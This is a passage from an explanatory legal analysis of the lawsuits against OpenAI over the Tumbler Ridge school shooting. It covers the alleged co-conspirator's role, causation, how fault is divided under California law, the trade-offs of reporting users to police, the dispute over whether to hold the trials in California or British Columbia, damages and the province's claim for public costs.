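On 6 October 2026, US prosecutors announced that they had charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. Bryant goes by Melody and uses female pronouns. The day after the attack, the RCMP had said it believed the shooter acted alone.

The shooter and Bryant met online about three years before the complaint, according to the FBI's sworn account in The Canadian Press' *New details in extensive FBI account* (2026). They lost touch while the shooter was in an institution, then talked every day for the six months before the attack. The complaint alleges that they discussed possible targets in August 2025 and prepared and coordinated the attack from November. In January 2026, the shooter allegedly asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall, and Bryant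 assured her she would not.

Bryant allegedly gave advice, sent money and helped set up a livestream. According to the complaint, she told the shooter in the final days that she did not have to go through with the attack, but Bryant kept helping and did not call the police.

Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and no court has convicted her. A grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's evidence and needs only probable cause, indicted her in October. Her trial was then due in December (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*), but by late November it had moved to 2027. Her lawyers say the government has misconstrued the nearly 74,000 texts between the two (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. prosecution opposes release of alleged co-conspirator in B.C. mass shooting*). On 7 December Judge Kymberly Evanson refused to release her before trial (The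 Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders alleged Tumbler Ridge shooting co-conspirator to remain in custody*).

If the allegations are true, Bryant knew far more about the attack than OpenAI's reviewers did in June 2025. She would have known about the change of target and the preparations, and she could have called the police on the day of the attack. Other people may have seen some of the warning signs. The shooter allegedly persuaded somebody to buy ammunition for her. The shooter also posted pictures of guns on a forum for violent videos and built a game on the online platform Roblox that simulated a mall shooting.

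None of this excuses OpenAI from a duty it had. Harm can have several legal causes, so OpenAI's silence could still be one of them even though Bryant also stayed silent. An accomplice's help is also part of the danger that a report to police should prevent, so it probably does not break the chain of causation between OpenAI's silence and the attack.

The chats could even help the plaintiffs. About six months before the attack, the shooter allegedly told Bryant she had stolen guns from the family safe and was hiding them in her room. An investigation still open in August might have found those guns, or the messages on her phone. The day before the attack, prosecutors say, she told Bryant she did not want to go ahead unless she knew someone would livestream it. That makes the plan look less fixed and easier to disrupt.

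The timing makes it harder for the plaintiffs to argue that a report would have prevented the attack, because the daily conversations and the alleged theft both came after OpenAI's review. If officers had visited in June, they might have found guns locked in a safe and a teenager who said she had been writing fiction, and closed the case in July.

Bryant's alleged role is a bigger problem for the claims about ChatGPT's answers. Bryant allegedly encouraged and advised the shooter every day while, according to OpenAI, the shooter's use of ChatGPT fell sharply. OpenAI can argue that the chatbot made no difference by then. The plaintiffs would need evidence that ChatGPT gave the shooter something Bryant did not, or that it helped her form the plan before she and Bryant were back in regular contact. California also recognises an exception where two independent causes would each have been enough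 to produce the harm. In that situation, neither wrongdoer can avoid liability by blaming the other.

### How California divides fault

If OpenAI is liable alongside others, the jury will usually assign each of them a percentage of the fault. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a defendant that was only partly at fault can still have to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. It pays only its own share of damages for pain, grief and emotional distress.

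Suppose a jury awards $2 million for medical care and $10 million for suffering, and finds OpenAI 20 percent responsible. The plaintiff could collect all of the medical award from OpenAI, but only $2 million of the award for suffering. She would have to seek the other $8 million from the shooter's estate and Bryant, who are unlikely to have it.

How a jury divides the blame matters more to some plaintiffs than to others. Maya Gebala may need care for the rest of her life, so much of her claim could be for economic losses. Most of the thirty people who sued in September have mainly psychological injuries, so their awards against OpenAI could be small if a jury put nearly all the blame on the shooter.

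Juries tend to blame the attacker most. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a gunman shot a man outside a bar with poor security. The jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the gunman, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim, and an appeal court let the bar benefit from that division.

OpenAI could ask the jury to assign some fault to the RCMP, even though it is not a defendant in these cases. OpenAI would have to show that the police were legally at fault, which is hard if they returned the guns because a court ordered them to. Blaming the shooter's mother for how she stored her guns would be risky because she was one of the victims.

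The division of fault also gives the plaintiffs a reason to pursue the aiding and abetting claim, though it is hard to prove. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that people who commit intentional wrongs cannot use Proposition 51 to reduce what they owe. OpenAI would probably fall into that category if it knowingly helped the shooter, but not if it was only careless.

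### The cost of false alarms

OpenAI's rule for when to report someone to police has to cover all its users, not just the attacker. Because very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone, even an accurate test for who will do so would produce mostly false alarms.

All figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose that in one year OpenAI's staff review 100,000 accounts whose users discuss violence but will never attack anyone, and 20 accounts whose users will. With a strict threshold for reporting to police, staff report half of the attackers and wrongly report 0.5 percent of the harmless users. With a looser threshold, they report 80 percent of the attackers and wrongly report 5 percent of the harmless users.

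| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 10 | 16 |
| Harmless users reported | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total reports | 510 | 5,016 |
| Reports for each true threat | 51 | About 314 |

The looser rule finds six more attackers but produces 4,506 more reports, or 751 for each additional attacker. A report also may not prevent an attack. If police stopped half of the attackers reported to them, the number of reports per attack prevented would be double the number per attacker found, or 102 under the strict rule and about 627 under the looser one.

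Whether that is too many depends on what the police do. Fifty polite conversations for each potential killer found might seem acceptable, but fifty armed raids would not. The number of reports also affects whether any one of them would have prevented the attack, because officers with hundreds of weak tips have less time for each. In Canada the burden might still be manageable. If 4 percent of the reports concerned users there, police across the country would receive about 20 a year under the strict rule and 200 under the looser one. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals worldwide in one recent quarter, which suggests that it can operate under a rule in the stricter range.

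The plaintiffs reply that this arithmetic uses the wrong group. They allege that trained reviewers had already picked this account out of the many violent conversations and recommended calling the police. If so, the relevant error rate is the rate among accounts that reviewers recommended reporting, which should be much lower than the rate among everyone who discusses violence. OpenAI could have followed its specialists' advice in a few serious cases without reporting thousands of people who were writing fiction or venting teenage anger.

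That is a good answer if the reviewers rarely recommended reporting users to police. If they did so often, and nearly all of those users turned out to be harmless, the decision not to report this one would look more reasonable than it does in hindsight. OpenAI's records should show how many of these recommendations its staff made in 2025 and how many the company followed. It would be harder to find out what became of the users it did not report, because there would be little record of those who never attacked anyone.

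## British Columbia's own suit and the dispute over where to hold the trials

Much of the evidence about what police could have done with a report from OpenAI is in British Columbia, and OpenAI argues that the trials should take place there. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) shows that the company was already asking for this on 2 September, the day the thirty survivors sued. Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported a further round of motions on 17 September. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September.

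### How a judge decides where a case belongs

An American federal court cannot transfer a case to another country. If Judge Corley agrees with OpenAI, she will dismiss the suits under the rule of forum non conveniens, and the plaintiffs will have to start again in Canada. She must first decide whether Canada offers an adequate court. If it does, she weighs private factors, such as access to witnesses and documents, and public factors, such as which community has more at stake. OpenAI must show that the balance clearly favours Canada.

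The leading case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). A small plane crashed in Scotland, killing six Scots. A representative of the passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted she sued there because American law was more favourable. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her suit. It held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's, because a foreigner is less likely to have chosen it for convenience. It also held that courts should normally give little weight to the fact that foreign law is less generous, unless the remedy abroad is so poor that it amounts to none.

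John Rice, the plaintiffs' Canadian lawyer, was just as open about his reasons when he told Mach (2026), in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, that Canadian damages are "massively dwarfed by the opportunity for damages available in California". OpenAI can quote that remark to support its motions.

Courts still give some weight to the foreign plaintiffs' choice of where to sue. In *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000), young Dominican baseball players sued the San Francisco Giants over alleged sexual abuse by one of the team's scouts. A judge in the court where Corley now sits dismissed the case in favour of the Dominican Republic. The Ninth Circuit reversed, noting that a foreign plaintiff's choice deserves less deference but still some. A defendant also has trouble arguing that its home city is inconvenient, but a court may still dismiss the case on that ground. In *Doud et al v. Kochai et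 al* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did so in a suit by two residents of Germany, although both defendants lived in the district.

### Whether British Columbia offers an adequate court

OpenAI should find this step fairly easy. The province has independent courts that regularly handle injury cases, and Maya Gebala's family sued OpenAI in one of them before moving their case to California.

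The Canadian court also needs authority over the defendants. As the manufacturers did in *Piper*, companies usually promise to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction and not to argue that the plaintiffs sued too late. Press coverage of OpenAI's motions mentions no such promises. Corley could make them a condition of dismissal and also require OpenAI to produce its American documents and employees in Canada.

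OpenAI has argued the reverse in another case. When Canadian media companies sued it in Ontario, OpenAI said that its entities were in the United States and should not have to litigate in Ontario, according to Mondaq's *Canadian media vs OpenAI*. The court disagreed, finding that OpenAI had not shown that the United States was clearly the better place for the case. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since that case was about copying from news websites and this one is about a shooting. The Ontario ruling also helps OpenAI a little, because it shows that Canadian courts are willing to hear cases against the company. But the plaintiffs can use the Ontario case to suggest that OpenAI's respect for Canadian courts depends on how much it might have to pay there.

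McIntyre reports that the individual plaintiffs opposed the move in a filing of 5 November, arguing that British Columbia's wrongful death law could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. If that is right, the families of the children who died can say that the province offers them no real remedy, which is their best argument that it is not an adequate place to hold the trials.

A Ninth Circuit precedent makes this difficult. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), survivors and relatives of the dead sued in Arizona over a plane crash in New Zealand. New Zealand law barred them from suing for compensation for their injuries because a public scheme pays accident victims instead, but the court still found New Zealand an adequate forum. The Tumbler Ridge parents can answer that New Zealand had replaced lawsuits with public compensation, while British Columbia lets them sue but only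 for very little. That distinction is fair, but it applies only to the death cases, since Maya Gebala and the thirty survivors could recover meaningful sums in British Columbia.

### Where the witnesses and records are

OpenAI's strongest practical argument, made in the motion MLex covered, is that a California court cannot compel evidence from the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials, who are in British Columbia. OpenAI wants that evidence because it bears on causation.

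The plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was in California. According to McIntyre, they also claim that two of the reviewers recommended contacting Canadian authorities. Those two may be the most important witnesses in the litigation. OpenAI could send current employees to testify in Vancouver, but a Canadian court could not simply order a former employee in San Francisco to appear.

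| Evidence | Where it is | How Corley could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and internal records | Mostly California | Direct order |
| RCMP officers and files | Canada | Request to a Canadian court |
| School records | British Columbia | Direct order, since the school district is now a plaintiff |
| Medical records | British Columbia | Partly through the province as a plaintiff, otherwise by request to a Canadian court |
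| James Cody Bryant, the alleged co-conspirator | US custody in Washington State | Subpoena, though Bryant could refuse to answer incriminating questions |

Courts in each country can get evidence from the other. Corley can send a formal request to a Canadian court, which can order a witness there to testify, and Canadian judges usually cooperate. A US statute lets American judges order people in their districts to provide evidence for foreign lawsuits. Both routes take time, and a witness who refuses to travel will probably appear only on video.

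In *Lueck*, the Ninth Circuit told judges to consider how important the witnesses are, not just how many each country has. Here each side's preferred location has essential evidence. Proving what OpenAI knew requires the staff who handled the account, and establishing what a warning would have achieved requires the police. OpenAI controls most of the Californian evidence and could promise to produce it in Canada, but the plaintiffs cannot promise to produce RCMP officers in California. OpenAI therefore has the better argument on this point, although documents and recorded testimony could reduce the problem considerably.

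Two factors that judges usually consider hardly matter in deciding where to hold these trials. The location of OpenAI's servers is unimportant because its staff can retrieve the records from anywhere. Jurors' possible need to visit the scene matters little because workers began tearing down the school in August, before the province sued.

Cost and speed are harder to assess. Travelling to San Francisco is a burden for a family from northern British Columbia, but the plaintiffs have accepted it. Starting again in Canada would delay the case. Jay Edelson, their American lawyer, argues that OpenAI has tried to slow earlier cases and that suing where the witnesses are will speed this one up, according to CKPG Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

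### Which community has more at stake

The public factors include local interest in the dispute, the burden on the court and its jurors, and the difficulty of applying foreign law. OpenAI says the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. In a passage that Weichel quotes, it argues that the province's interest in these "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there. It also warns that the American trials would overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions. In April, Premier David Eby referred to a coroner's inquest and said a public inquiry remained possible.

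An inquest or inquiry can explain how the shooter got her guns, but it does not decide whether OpenAI owes anyone money. California's interest also seems stronger than OpenAI suggests. The plaintiffs say that managers in California received a warning from their own staff and decided to ignore it, which goes beyond objecting to a product that a Californian company sold abroad. Californians have good reason to care whether a local company handles threats of violence responsibly, since many of the people such threats endanger live in California.

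Even if the trials stay in San Francisco, Californian law may not apply to every question. When the laws of two places conflict, California's courts apply the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. Corley could therefore keep the cases and still apply British Columbia's limits on damages, which would deprive the plaintiffs of much of what they hoped to gain by suing in California.

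The plaintiffs can rely on *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which a Mexican man died in a car crash in California. Mexico capped damages for wrongful death, but the California Supreme Court refused to apply the cap because it was meant to protect Mexican defendants and the case had none. By the same reasoning, British Columbia would have little interest in protecting OpenAI from paying British Columbians. But the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the same court applied Oklahoma law to a man's asbestos claim because he had inhaled the asbestos in Oklahoma. The plaintiffs would need to persuade Corley that the alleged wrong took place in OpenAI's offices, even though the injuries happened in Tumbler Ridge.

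Corley does not appear to have ruled on the forum motions by early December. She can decide them before or after OpenAI's motion of 18 November, in which the company argues that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. If she first dismisses the cases so that they can be heard in Canada, she will not have to rule on either argument. The plaintiffs could appeal such a dismissal immediately, whereas OpenAI would normally have to wait until the end of the case to appeal a refusal to dismiss.

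### What the choice of court is worth

In 1978, the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in three cases about people with catastrophic injuries. Adjusted for inflation, the cap was about C$475,000 in July 2026, according to Mach. It does not apply to compensation for medical care or lost earnings. California has no general cap on damages for pain and suffering outside medical malpractice.

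Rice told Mach that even a punitive award ten times the Canadian record of C$1.5 million would be too little to punish a company that had raised more than US$100 billion in its latest funding round. Edelson spoke in April of asking a California jury for more than US$1 billion, and gave Maya Gebala's injuries as his example.

The table compares possible awards to one catastrophically injured plaintiff. The Canadian limit on damages for pain and suffering and the record punitive award are Mach's figures, and the other figures are assumptions. The two California columns differ only in the size of the punitive award.

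| Part of the award | British Columbia (C$ million) | California, punitive award equal to compensation (US$ million) | California, punitive award nine times compensation (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and lost earnings | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Pain and suffering | 0.475 | 85 | 85 |
| Punitive damages | 1.5 | 100 | 900 |
| Total | About 17 | 200 | 1,000 |

Edelson's demand of a billion dollars for one person would therefore require an extraordinary verdict. The jury would have to award US$100 million in compensation, and the courts would have to uphold punitive damages nine times as large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that when compensation is already substantial, a punitive award of the same size may be the most the Constitution allows. On that basis, the middle column is a more realistic upper end than the last, though even it assumes a very large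 award for suffering.

The table also leaves out the division of fault. If a California jury found OpenAI 20 percent responsible, the company would owe US$17 million of the US$85 million for suffering. In British Columbia, a defendant who is partly at fault must generally pay a blameless plaintiff's whole award and then try to recover the other parties' shares from them. OpenAI could therefore owe the full C$475,000 there. Ignoring exchange rates, 20 percent of a Californian award for suffering would be worth more than that only if the award exceeded about 2.4 million.

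That matters for the thirty people who sued in September. Suppose a teacher with psychological injuries could win C$150,000 for suffering in British Columbia, or US$500,000 from a California jury that blamed OpenAI for 20 percent of the harm. She would collect the full C$150,000 from OpenAI in Canada, but only US$100,000 of the California award. For her, the main financial advantage of suing in California would be the chance of punitive damages.

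Bereaved parents have far more to lose if the cases move to British Columbia. The province's Family Compensation Act mainly replaces the financial support a dead relative would have provided, and children rarely support their parents. Rice told Mach there is "almost nothing" to recover under the act for a child's death. According to CKPG Today, his firm also says the province does not allow the children's estates to sue OpenAI for damages. California compensates parents for losing a child's love and companionship. An estate there can also bring a survival action, which pursues a claim the victim held before death, and may seek punitive damages through it.

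Plaintiffs also face more risk in Canada because a party who loses in British Columbia usually has to pay part of the winner's legal costs, while each side in an American case normally pays its own. Many suits that American courts dismiss on this ground never reach trial elsewhere, because the plaintiffs settle for little or give up. That outcome is less likely in Canada than in many countries, since its courts work well and these plaintiffs already have a Vancouver firm. Still, moving the cases would greatly weaken their position in settlement talks.

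A billion-dollar judgment would be small for OpenAI, about 0.12 percent of the US$852 billion at which the company said in March that investors had valued it. Edelson conceded that it would not make "a big dent" in the company's finances, and said his main goal was to get a dangerous product off the market.

### The province's claim for public costs

British Columbia and the Board of Education of School District 59, which owned the school, filed their joint complaint on 21 September. Sharma, the AI governance commentator, matched its eight claims to the first eight in *Stacey v. Altman*, which range from failure to warn the police to defective design. The families' other three claims (wrongful death, a survival action and a claim under the Unfair Competition Law) have no obvious use for a government seeking to recover its own costs.

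The matching claims show that the lawyers for the province and the families have adopted the same legal theory, but they are not further evidence for it. A ruling against the families on most of these claims would probably defeat the province's case as well. Attorney General Niki Sharma, who has since left that post, said the province's case was "running parallel" to the families' and the two legal teams were in close contact, according to Weichel. Eby had promised that the province would join only if doing so did not interfere with the families' access to justice, The Canadian Press reported.

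The province's suit differs from the others in the costs it seeks to recover from OpenAI: policing and emergency response, health care, victim services, trauma counselling, replacement staff, the demolition of the school, and a new school and wellness centre. It does not give a total. Officials have said that any proceeds would support the town, including the new school.

American courts often refuse to make a wrongdoer pay for public services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), the city sued a railway for the cost of an evacuation after tank cars derailed. The Ninth Circuit, applying Arizona law, held that the public should bear the cost of emergency services unless a statute provides otherwise. A California appeal court took a similar approach in *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), in which a county wanted anti-nuclear protesters to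 pay for policing their blockade of a power plant. The reasoning is that taxpayers fund police and fire services so that they are available in emergencies, and that legislators should decide when someone must repay the cost.

The province repeatedly calls its costs "extraordinary, non-recurring". Sharma reads this as an attempt to avoid the rule by distinguishing them from the routine expenses of government. The distinction has some appeal for the secondary school, since towns of 2,400 people rarely have to replace one because of a massacre. But the evacuation in Flagstaff was not routine either, so the province will probably need a better argument to recover the cost of the initial police and ambulance response.

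The province's strongest claim may be for the school itself. The rule about public services does not stop a government from suing over damage to its own property, and the school district owned the building. OpenAI can argue that the shooting caused bullet holes and broken doors, and that officials chose to demolish a building they could have repaired. The plaintiffs would answer that nobody could reasonably send children back into that library. Even if the court accepts this, a jury would have to separate the cost of replacing what the town lost from the cost of improvements, especially for the wellness centre.

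The health care costs raise a different problem. The province has a real loss, because the public pays most of an injured child's hospital bills in Canada. But that loss arises only from injuries to other people, and the common law usually leaves the injured person to sue. A general British Columbia statute, the Health Care Costs Recovery Act, lets the province recover treatment costs from a wrongdoer. The complaint relies on California common law instead, and it is unclear whether a California court would apply the statute.

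A precedent from Corley's own court is more encouraging. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let school districts pursue negligence claims against social media companies over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. The districts alleged that the companies had harmed students continuously for years and disrupted the schools' work. A single attack looks more like the emergency in Flagstaff, but the cost of the counselling and replacement staff that Tumbler Ridge needed afterwards resembles the districts' costs.

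### The statute British Columbia does not have

British Columbia passed laws to help it sue tobacco companies and later opioid companies. The Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act of 2000 lets the government sue in its own name for the cost of treating a whole population. The government can use statistics instead of proving how each patient became ill, and in some circumstances the manufacturers have to disprove causation. The Opioid Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act of 2018 follows the same model. The tobacco litigation lasted more than two decades and contributed to a C$32.5 billion settlement for the provinces, territories and smokers, which a court approved in 2025.

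Sharma points out that the province cites no comparable statute against OpenAI. In March 2024, Niki Sharma introduced a bill that would have let the government recover public costs from companies whose products harm people's health, and ministers said it could apply to social media. The government paused the bill a month later, after several social media companies agreed to talks about online safety. Even that law might have suited this case poorly, because statistical evidence is useful for claims about thousands of smokers but not for deciding what one shooter would have done after a police visit. The province writes that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", but to recover damages it must prove that a call probably would have prevented it.

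The missing statute also creates a risk for OpenAI in British Columbia, the forum it has asked for, because the law there may not stay as favourable as it is now. The tobacco law applied to conduct that predated it, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2005. If Corley sent the litigation to British Columbia, the legislature could try to pass a similar law against AI companies while the case was under way. The province would then be suing under rules it had written. Nothing suggests that it plans to do this, and a law aimed at one American company could cause diplomatic and commercial trouble.

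### Whether the province's choice undermines OpenAI's motion

OpenAI's September motions rely heavily on British Columbia's interest in judging its own institutions. The provincial government, which is responsible for many of those institutions, then chose to sue in San Francisco. Asked why, Niki Sharma told reporters that the decision not to report the shooter was made in the United States, according to Weichel. The province's choice makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it is protecting British Columbia from an American court.

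The suit also weakens the argument about evidence. As plaintiffs, the province and the school district must produce relevant documents in their control, and OpenAI can question their officials. By suing, the province has exposed itself to questions about why hospital staff discharged the shooter and what the school knew about her. If a jury found that public bodies had been careless, it could reduce the damages they recover.

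The province's lawsuit does not, however, give Corley power over RCMP officers or files, because the RCMP is a federal force, even though it polices most of British Columbia under contract. The province also has financial reasons for preferring California, and its preference does not reduce the distance witnesses would have to travel to San Francisco.

India also chose to sue in an American court after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. It sued the American company in New York on the victims' behalf, arguing that its own courts were not equipped for the case. A federal judge sent the litigation to India anyway, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1987. An Indian subsidiary had run the plant with Indian staff, and most of the evidence about the leak was in India. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the people who reviewed the account and decided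 not to call the police worked mainly in California. That difference and the province's choice make OpenAI's motion weaker than when the company filed it, but the RCMP evidence still gives Corley a substantial reason to grant it.
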